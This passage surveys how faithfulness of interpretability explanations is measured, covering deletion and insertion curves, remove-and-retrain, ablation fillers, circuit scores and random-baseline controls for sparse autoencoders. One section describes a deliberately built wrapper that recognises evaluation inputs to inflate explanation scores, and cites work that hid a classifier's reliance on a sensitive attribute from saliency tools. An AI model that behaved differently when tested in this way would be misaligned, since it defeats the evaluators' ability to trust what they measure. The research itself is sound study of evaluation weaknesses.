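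Removing the top two of four features leaves the bottom two, so the deletion curve measures how well the model performs on lower-ranked features, while the insertion curve measures how well it performs on higher-ranked ones. *READ* (2026), which ranks regions of video clips, points out that deleting the least relevant regions first keeps the same regions as insertion does. The two tests are then equivalent only if they use the same filler for the missing regions. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the original deletion test sets pixels to zero, while the original insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image.

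Redundancy affects the two curves differently, as it does with circuits. If a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for the label, the insertion curve rises sharply once the first dog is inserted, while the deletion curve stays high until both dogs are removed.

### Scores for highlighted words

For text, *ERASER* applies the same two tests to a set of highlighted words. Let *p* be the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. The scores are

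comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(highlighted words alone)

If a saliency method ranks the words but doesn't select any, the benchmark takes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averages the scores. This kind of average drop is called the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC).

The direction of a good score varies from one measure to the next. For the four-feature example, with the top two features highlighted where a score needs a fixed set, the scores are:

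| Score | Calculation | Value | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | Area under the deletion curve | 0.375 | Low |
| AOPC | (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 5 | 0.5 | High |
| Insertion area | Area under the insertion curve | 0.69 | High |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.9 − 0.3 | 0.6 | High |
| Sufficiency | 0.9 − 0.8 | 0.1 | Low |

Some researchers plot the chance that the predicted class changes, rather than the probability of the original class. This reverses how both curves are read, so in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) a high area under the deletion curve and a low area under the insertion curve are good.

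Because all these values depend on the model, the benchmark also reports the scores of a random ranking. On a dataset of factual claims to check against documents, rankings from LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions on many altered copies of the text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014. A random ranking had 0.034 and 0.122. Rankings based on the model's attention weights had 0.037 and 0.122, which is practically the same as random. On film reviews, the attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words that people had marked as evidence, yet LIME again did better on both faithfulness scores. (The next section covers ways of inflating these scores.)

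### Curves over circuit sizes

The same procedure works inside a network. A researcher ranks heads, neurons or dictionary features by estimated importance, keeps or ablates a growing number of them, and plots the task score against that number. The result that 200 neurons nearly reproduced subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B is one point on such a curve.

Gao and colleagues plotted both kinds of curve for their weight-sparse transformers. For the first, they repeated their search for the smallest circuit at a range of target losses. Because each search starts afresh, a larger circuit need not contain the smaller ones, as it would in an insertion curve. The sparse model's roughly 16-fold advantage in circuit size held across the whole range. Learning which parts to keep also gave much smaller circuits at every target loss than ranking the parts by a gradient-based estimate.

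The second curve comes from ablating circuits of increasing size while leaving the rest of the model running. Ablating even the small circuits severely damaged the model's performance, and ablating larger ones made it only slightly worse. This is what one would expect if a few parts account for most of the performance, but the flat stretch of the curve can't show whether the parts added later matter because, as with the simple completeness score, removing one indispensable part is enough to cause the damage.

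### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to both curves is that a photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. The probability of "dog" may fall because the evidence for a dog is gone or because the model behaves erratically on strange images, and the deletion curve does not distinguish between these causes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a model can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. Their image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. They then trained new classifiers from scratch on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining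 tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original classifier's accuracy fell mostly because it was unfamiliar with such images.

They turned this comparison into a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). For each saliency method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained five new networks on each altered dataset. The further the new networks' accuracy fell, the better the ranking. They also tested two controls that did not use the model, a random ranking and a filter that picks out edges in the image.

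Three widely used methods did worse than the random ranking at every level on all three datasets. The first ranks pixels by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each pixel. The second, integrated gradients, adds up these gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. The third, guided backpropagation, changes how the gradient passes backwards through the network. All three had appeared to work when tested without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, was also no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the values before averaging them and one that takes their variance, beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

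Hooker and colleagues also retrained on only the top-ranked pixels, and nearly all the methods scored about the same. This is unsurprising if a random tenth of the pixels is almost enough to train on. It suggests that a sufficiency test can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones when the input is very redundant.

### What retraining changes

Retraining brings the damaged images into the training distribution, but it also produces a different network from the one that the saliency method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information.

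Hooker and colleagues show how much the two models can differ using an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones. They count this as a success for the method.

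This result can also be read as showing that retraining correctly identifies which features carry information about the label but is misleading about what the original model computes. In the formula used to generate the data, a single random disturbance affects all 16 features. A least-squares model gives weight to the uninformative features because they help it subtract that disturbance, so removing them takes away something the original model uses. The retrained model can do without them because it cancels the disturbance using the four remaining features.

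Redundant pixels can also hide differences between methods. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, argue that a retrained classifier needs only one pixel that still separates the classes, so accuracy does not fall until every such pixel is gone. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and hardly at all in the third. If two methods both rank the third pixel last, the one that ranks the second pixel above the first is closer to the truth. But both methods get the same score, because accuracy falls only after the first two pixels have both been removed.

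Removing pixels can also add information. If a saliency method marks exactly the pixels of a bird and the experimenter paints them grey, they leave a bird-shaped grey hole, and a retrained network can learn to classify the image from that outline. Researchers call this leakage. It would make a good ranking look bad, because the network's accuracy stays high after the removal. It could partly explain why the three basic methods did worse than random.

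Masks can also distort the output of a network that has not been retrained. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) took a small picture of a bird to which a network gave a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". They searched for a ranking of the picture's pixels that would support "frog" and found one with an insertion area of 0.71, compared with about 0.90 for the best ranking for the correct label. Every visible pixel came from a picture of a bird, so the choice of which pixels to hide must have supplied much of the evidence for "frog".

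Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second requirement to the insertion test. The first, which they call completeness (in another sense of the word), is that a saliency method should reach a high insertion area for labels to which the model gives a high probability on the full image. The second, soundness, is that it should not reach a high area for labels to which the model gives a low probability. Together, these requirements mean that the insertion area should roughly track the model's probability for every label. The frog ranking fails the soundness requirement badly. Gupta and colleagues worry less than Hooker and colleagues about unfamiliar inputs, because image networks usually continue to work on masked images. The fall to 0.5% shows that whether they do depends heavily on how much of the image the experimenter hides and in what pattern.

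### Better fillers and a bias towards blur

Several fixes keep retraining but change what replaces the removed pixels. According to Park and colleagues, ROAD (Remove and Debias) fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to make the mask's outline hard to see, while EVAL-X trains one extra network on images with a random half of the pixels hidden and uses it to measure the fall in accuracy. They think both methods still suffer from removing pixels completely or not at all. Their own version shifts the whole image away from the pattern that the saliency method found, uses an image generator to make the result look realistic again, and then retrains.

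Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAR and ROAD share. They blurred saliency maps before using them to rank pixels. A blurred map is computed from the original map alone, so it can't contain more information about the model. Yet the blurred maps usually scored better, lowering the retrained networks' accuracy more than the originals did in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD, although some differences were small.

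They also give an example in which the score improves while the map loses all its information. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. A saliency map marks the first pixel for some models and the second for others, so the map reveals which kind of model it came from. Removing the marked pixel removes the information about the label only some of the time. If every map is changed to mark the first pixel, removing the marked pixel always removes that information and the score improves, but the map no longer reveals anything about the model.

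Blurring a noisy estimate removes information but may still make it more accurate, since averaging neighbouring pixels cancels some of the noise. Comparing two random rankings avoids this problem, because neither depends on the model. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing half the pixels at random left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, whereas a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

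In the original ROAR results, Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Those two methods may have found what the network relies on, or they may have scored best because of the shape of their masks, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) returned to testing the original network without retraining. They scored more than 15 saliency methods on the same network with 11 fillers, including zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods by deletion area changed a great deal with the filler.

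They prove that this happens even in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the inputs are 10 and 1 and their weights are 1 and 5. Setting the first input to zero changes the output by 10, and setting the second to zero changes it by 5, so the first is more important by this test. Adding 0.5 to an input instead changes the output by 0.5 for the first and 2.5 for the second, so the second is more important. Zeroing inputs therefore favours saliency methods that multiply each weight by its input, and adding noise favours methods that use the weights alone. A method can score best because it measures importance the same way the test does. In the study of language-model attributions above, for example, one method zeroes features and measures the effect, so in theory no other method should beat it on a deletion test that measures the same effect.

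Rankings by insertion area looked more stable, but worryingly, this was because an average of 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, measured by the distance between the network's internal representation of each image and that of the nearest training example. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. An insertion curve starts from an image that is all filler, so a method scores higher the sooner it restores an image the network can recognise.

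Picard and colleagues want a filler that removes information without making the image strange, and none of the existing ones did both. Most of the images made entirely of filler still led the network to predict some class with confidence. Filling gaps with a realistic picture from an image generator can leave the evidence in place. If a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, for example, the generator will replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that brings the activations just before the output layer as close to zero as possible. This filler gave a better trade-off than the others, but it has to be computed separately for each network, and the search may not find the best image.

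For video, *READ* compares two ways of removing a region. One replaces the region with the average of the clip. The other drops it from the sequence, which avoids having to choose a filler but gives the model a shorter input.

### Metrics that disagree

Even with an agreed filler, different tests can prefer different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a model of four features whose output is 1 when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05 respectively. Three explanations each highlight two features:

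| Highlighted features | Output on these alone | Output on the other two | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The pair of features 2 and 3 scores best on sufficiency, and the pair 3 and 4 scores best on comprehensiveness. Features 1 and 2 lower the output most when removed individually, yet as a pair they score worst on both tests. A third test measures how well an explanation's importance values predict the effect of removing one feature at a time, and the explanation that highlights features 1 and 2 scores best on it. The example involves no noise or unfamiliar inputs, and adding a feature never lowers the output.

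Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most such disagreements come from testing different claims, not from measurement error. Highlighting two features can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. They think the purpose of the explanation should decide which claim to test. Their case study is the notice a US lender must send after refusing credit, which has to state the principal reasons for the decision. The law supports some choices about how to test such a notice and leaves others open. They are less definite about whether the choice of filler is part of the claim or only affects how well the claim is measured.

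Recent work on saliency mostly no longer looks for one decisive score. In tests on models that outline objects in images, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion ranked the methods differently from deletion and tended to favour broader maps, so it does not rank methods by insertion alone. Akter et al. (2026) studied tumour image classifiers in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They treat the curves as one kind of evidence about what a model relies on, because the result depends on the filler, the regions and the order of removal.

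*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* searches directly for rankings with a large area under the insertion curve and a small area under the deletion curve. It uses two kinds of filler in its evaluation because the scores are known to be sensitive to the choice. A ranking optimised for these curves does well on what they measure, but its high score is weaker evidence that it is right in any other sense. The same is true of a low squared error from an autoencoder trained to minimise it.

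### Replacement values inside the network

A head or a feature needs a filler as much as a pixel does. Suppose a head's activation has two entries. The first is 5 whenever a name should come next. The second is +1 if that name is "Mary" and −1 if it is "John". On a prompt where the answer is "Mary", the activation is (5, 1), and an experimenter who wants to ablate the head has several options:

| Replacement | New activation | What later layers can still use |
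|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (0, 0) | Nothing |
| Noise | Different each time | A blurred version of both entries |
| Average over the task's prompts | (5, 0) | That a name comes next |
| Value from a prompt with the answer "John" | (5, −1) | That a name comes next, and evidence for the wrong name |
| Constant chosen by optimisation | Depends on the model | Whatever helps most across all prompts |

Replacing the removed part with noise or zeros can push a model far from its usual activations. Miller and colleagues describe a version of the noise method that adds noise to the embeddings of the input words, which changes everything computed from them. Averages and resampled values (values taken from other prompts) keep the model closer to normal.

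An average can still be a value the later layers have never received. In the example, the second entry is always +1 or −1, so (5, 0) never occurs. What an average preserves also depends on the text it is taken over. The first entry stays at 5 when averaged over prompts from the same task, but it would be much lower when averaged over all kinds of text, most of which doesn't call for a name. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template as the Mary and John prompts, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged over the code they trained the model on. Both call this mean ablation, but Gao and colleagues' version removes far more.

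An optimised value is the constant that reduces performance least when it replaces the part on every prompt. Because it never changes, it carries no information about which answer is right on a given prompt, and because it is the best constant, any lost performance can't be due to a bad choice of constant. It can still encode the most common answer, so if 80% of the prompts end in "Mary", the best constant will favour "Mary". Picard and colleagues instead optimised their filler image to leave the network with as little evidence as possible.

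Unfamiliar activations bias sufficiency and necessity tests in opposite directions. In a sufficiency test, the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, and any general disruption lowers the circuit's score, so the circuit may be better than it looks. In a necessity test, the same disruption exaggerates the circuit's importance, as with the downstream breakage described earlier. Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation against the criticism that it can push a model into unnatural states. They argue that such states should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help, and so are unlikely to make a circuit look too good. This defence works for their sufficiency results, but not for the damage they observed when they removed the circuits.

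Retraining doesn't help much here, because the aim is to understand the original model. Gao and colleagues do something slightly similar when they rescale a circuit's final logits before scoring it, but they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues tested how much these choices matter for the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then varied the method while keeping the circuit and the task fixed. The score is again the share of the intact model's logit difference that the circuit keeps, which was 87% in the original study. Across the methods, it ranged from below 0%, where the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, to above 100%, where the circuit favors the right name by a larger margin than the whole model does.

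Three choices account for much of this. The first is whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. Ablating connections gave much higher scores. The second is the replacement value. Values from other prompts gave lower scores than averages did, though the difference was statistically clear for heads but not for connections. The third is whether to ablate a head only at the token positions where the circuit doesn't use it or to ignore positions. Ignoring positions lowered the scores. Ablating connections at specific positions, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it, gave a median well above 100%. An exact copy of the mechanism should score 100%, so this is also a failure.

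Smaller details also affected the circuit's score. It was higher for prompts that mention the names in one order than in the other, and higher when the averages came from a larger set of sentences.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts first, then computed the circuit's average as a percentage of the intact model's. Computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gives a much higher figure. For example, if the intact model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0, the first method gives 2.0 / 2.05, or 98%. The second gives the average of 75% and 1,000%, or about 538%. Some of the real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the intact model's logit difference on them was close to zero.

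Neither average shows how much the score varies between prompts. On many prompts, the circuit's score was far from 100% even when the average was close to 100%, so the circuit imitates the model only on average. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. They found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits, one for writing documentation in Python code and one for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

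The original 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to test it. Miller and colleagues add that researchers using another method might have included different connections in the circuit and explained the algorithm differently.

### Models whose algorithm is known

Testing the methods on a model whose circuit is known in advance might settle the matter. Miller and colleagues did this with tiny transformers built without training, using Tracr, a program that translates a hand-written algorithm into weights. The researcher therefore knows exactly what the model computes.

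One of these models outputs, at each position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads uses its connection from the input only to get the position of each character. Because positions are the same for every string, replacing the connection's value with its value on another string doesn't change the output, and the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information, and the model fails.

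An earlier study had used three automatic methods to search for the circuits in such models, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. All three replaced removed parts with values from other inputs, or approximated doing so, while the list of correct connections assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues used a list based on values from other inputs, and adapted two of the methods to work with connections instead of whole components, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

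So even complete knowledge of the algorithm doesn't determine a single correct circuit, because the circuit also depends on whether we count working out the positions as part of the task. When a benchmark scores search methods against a list of known connections, that list reflects one choice, and the benchmark can penalise a method based on the other.

### What a pair of prompts shares

Swapping activations between the Merkel and Biden prompts in the first section missed whatever the two prompts had in common. Gao and colleagues ran into the same problem with a task in which the model continues Python code after a variable defined earlier as a set or a string. The model should write ".add" after a set and "+=" after a string. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the line that defines the variable, so they use the same variable name.

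To answer correctly, the model has to find the line that set up this variable, which requires having the variable's name at the end of the prompt. Part of the circuit copies the name there. Both prompts in a pair use the same name, so swapping activations between them doesn't reveal this part. Other pairs use other names, so replacing the activation with its average over a large body of code removes the name, and the model fails.

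In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores by swapping within pairs, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying as explanations, so they prefer averages. Their circuits did badly when values from other code replaced the removed parts. This kind of replacement is closer to what causal scrubbing requires, a stricter test that a later section covers.

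## Scores that a meaningless explanation can reach

A score is evidence for a decomposition only if a meaningless one would have scored worse. Suppose 90% of good autoencoders reach 0.7 on some test, and 80% of meaningless ones do too. If an autoencoder was equally likely to be good or meaningless before the test, reaching 0.7 raises the probability that it is good from 50% to only 53%. If just 5% of meaningless autoencoders reach 0.7, the probability rises to 95%. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to run the same test on a control, an explanation they have deliberately made meaningless.

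Some of the experiments above used random rankings of pixels and words as controls. A good control is hard to design because it should lack whatever the test is meant to detect but otherwise resemble the real explanation as closely as possible. Almost any explanation beats a control that is too crude, while a control that still contains some of what the test is meant to detect can score well enough to make a sound test look worthless.

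### Randomising the network behind a saliency map

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They computed a map for an image, replaced the network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map after each step. If the map stays the same, it does not depend on the weights and cannot help anyone find faults in the network. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, they do not explain how the images relate to their labels.

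The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with GradCAM. The maps from these two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without a network.

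For integrated gradients, and for the simpler method of multiplying the gradient by the input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. A bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomised, because both methods multiply by the input and so keep the image visible whatever the network computes. The ranking of pixels by absolute importance also remained similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

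Critics have objected to the test on two grounds. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute failures on the test to the choice of task. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a blank background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a correct map of a trained network may well resemble the map of a random one. They designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for the random one. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test, done carefully, is too weak to distinguish between most methods.

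Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures change. A common measure is structural similarity, which compares small patches of two maps *A* and *B*. Leaving out a factor for the average brightness, it is

similarity = (2 × covariance of *A* and *B* + *c*) / (variance of *A* + variance of *B* + *c*)

where *c* is a small constant. Low similarity counts as a pass. Take *c* = 0.01 and variances of 1. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 have a similarity of about 0.50, while two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of 0 and a similarity of about 0.005. Pure noise therefore gets a nearly perfect result, and the noisier of two saliency methods has an advantage over the other.

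Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the top layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, and if they don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either. A faithful method will therefore give the lake little importance both before and after randomisation. In networks with connections that skip layers, even the output is partly preserved. When they randomised a layer of one such network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. On a test that covers parts of the image with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, although it did worse under randomisation.

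Both groups agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they object to how passes and failures are interpreted. A failure is a good reason to try the method on a task where researchers know the right map, but it is not conclusive. A large change in the map does not show that the method is good. The plain gradient passed this test, yet it did worse than a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

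### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that scores can also rise without any change to the explanations. They studied ERASER's two scores, which compare a model's confidence on a full text with its confidence on the text without the highlighted words (comprehensiveness) or on the highlighted words alone (sufficiency).

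They started with a classifier of film reviews and a saliency method, and treated the top 10% of words in each review as the explanation. From every training review they made two texts, one with only the explanation and one with only the remaining words. They then trained a second network, the case detector, to recognise whether a text was a complete review, an explanation or a remainder, and which label the explanation was for. This is not difficult, because a tenth of a review's words on their own do not read like a review.

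Finally, they put a wrapper around the classifier. If the detector recognises a complete review, the wrapper returns the classifier's own answer. If it recognises an explanation for "positive", the wrapper returns "positive" with a confidence of 1, and if it recognises the remainder, with a confidence of 0. Suppose the classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident without the highlighted words. The wrapper raises comprehensiveness from 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the highest value possible for this review.

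| Method that chose the words | Comprehensiveness without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |

The wrapper did not change the classifier's F1 score on complete reviews. Yet random words with the wrapper scored far above the best real method without it, and the wrapper reversed the ranking of the three real methods. Sufficiency rose much less, by 0.05 on average, because the classifier was already 86% confident when given only the highlighted words.

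Meaningless explanations can still score well when the evaluator is trained on incomplete texts. EVAL-X trains its evaluator this way and is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found two simple codes of this kind that reach the best possible EVAL-X scores.

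The experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on how a model treats inputs that occur only in the test, and that a developer can change this treatment without affecting normal use. It does not show that ordinary training would produce such a wrapper, because Hsia and colleagues built theirs deliberately. They cite earlier work that used a similar wrapper for a more worrying purpose, hiding a classifier's reliance on a sensitive attribute from LIME and another saliency method.

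Most decompositions have a milder version of this problem. The language model stays fixed, but researchers often report the same quantity that they fitted the autoencoder or circuit to. A fair control is a meaningless explanation optimised in the same way. With the wrapper, random words score 0.65 and attention weights score 0.89, a difference of only 0.24. Even that difference probably reflects how easily the detector recognises each kind of altered text, since Hsia and colleagues attribute most of the remaining shortfall to the detector's mistakes.

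### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues followed their synthetic experiment with a control of this kind on real language models. They trained autoencoders on the same data with the same settings but kept part of each one random:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the vectors that determine when each feature is active stay random. The activation thresholds and the directions can still change.
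- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.

The last of these came from an observation about normal training. After 5% of a training run, most of one autoencoder's directions had barely moved, but its explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of the run.

They compared the autoencoders on explained variance and three other scores. For interpretability, one language model wrote a description of a feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate it. For probing, they picked the single feature that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as a profession, and trained a classifier on it. For causal editing, they took a sentence like "Paris is in France" and swapped in feature values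 from "Tokyo". The edited model should output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language people speak there. The editing score averages success at changing the one fact and success at preserving the others.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best baseline for each score came close to full training: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The table gives three of the scores for each baseline, including those on Llama-3-8B, for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active features:

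| Autoencoder | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

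No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Among the Gemma baselines, the frozen decoder did best on probing but explained only 57% of the variance. That fell to 43% when its directions were drawn uniformly at random instead of in proportion to how real activations vary. Across both models, two Gemma layers and two designs, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The other 19 comparisons do not show that full training and the baselines perform equally, because each autoencoder had only three runs.

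The baselines may also not be entirely meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, so the soft-frozen decoder cannot represent that feature exactly. The decoder can still learn a good deal about the feature, however. If *r* is the starting direction and *f* is a feature perpendicular to it, the vector 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* obeys the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 to *f*. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to *f* would typically have a similarity of only about 0.1. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

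Probing uses only the coefficients, which the encoder produces. The encoder is fully trained when the decoder is frozen, so the frozen encoder is the better control for this score. It reached 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.72 for full training, which is about 60% of the gain from full training. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, because a few of its tens of thousands of random features will match a given concept by chance.

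The editing score has a less obvious floor. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. One frozen autoencoder for Llama collapsed in training, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.50, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained version of the same design scored 0.527. The near-tie on Llama is little evidence about the baselines, because hardly any of the autoencoders edited facts successfully. On Gemma's layer 12, where the score separates the autoencoders more clearly, the soft-frozen decoder did as well as full training, while the frozen decoder scored far lower.

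The claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders overstates how well the baselines do. Still, a probing score of 0.70 or an interpretability score of 0.87 does not show that an autoencoder has learned the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a judgment of autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each score separately.

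### Autoencoders trained on random networks

One can also train the autoencoder normally and remove the learning from the language model instead, which is closer to what Adebayo and colleagues did. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and versions whose weights they had replaced with random values of similar size. As another control, they gave a trained model random noise in place of each word's embedding, drawn anew each time the word appeared.

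In many settings, explained variance and interpretability were similar for the trained and random models. Only the noise control did clearly worse, with interpretability near chance. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Loss recovered is uninformative here, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the splice.

A likely reason is that the structure comes from the text. Any particular word is rare, so the input is already a sparse combination of directions, *x* = *Dz* with most entries of *z* at zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which has the same sparse coefficients *z* but different directions. A network's nonlinear steps complicate this, but in small simulations random networks seemed to preserve the structure and sometimes strengthen it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or strengthening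 matters more in transformers.

The features of a random network are not false. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature responds to the word "trainers", and the activation really does contain that word. What it lacks is any sign of learned computation. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

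entropy = −(sum over tokens of *p* × ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to ten tokens has an entropy of about 2.3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed lower. High entropy alone proves nothing, since the noise control had it too, but only the trained models had features that combined high entropy with a description that predicted their activity well.

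Heap and colleagues' result concerns the average interpretability score, which a dictionary of single words can raise as easily as a dictionary of learned concepts. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one, and they cite earlier studies of a one-layer transformer and of chess-playing models where the difference was clear.

### Random sets of connections

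Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits for copying text with 100 random sets containing the same number of connections, and every circuit scored higher than all 100. A circuit no better than a random set would rank first among the 101 only about 1% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

Random sets of connections are still a weak control, because they hardly ever work. In the largest model, a circuit keeps about 2.8% of the connections. A random set of that size has a probability of 0.028³, or about 1 in 45,000, of including a particular chain of three connections, and the researchers did not require the random sets to be connected. Most of them probably contain no complete route for the copied word to reach the output. Even connections chosen for their importance can fail in this way. A rival search method ranks connections separately and can return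 disconnected ones. At the same circuit size, it recovered only 2 to 15% of the accuracy of the larger models, compared with 79 to 99% for the method that produced the 75 circuits.

The search selected each circuit to preserve the model's output on this task, while the random sets were not optimised. Beating the random sets shows that the search found something useful for copying, but not that the chosen connections are the ones that belong in an explanation, since circuits with quite different connections passed equally well.

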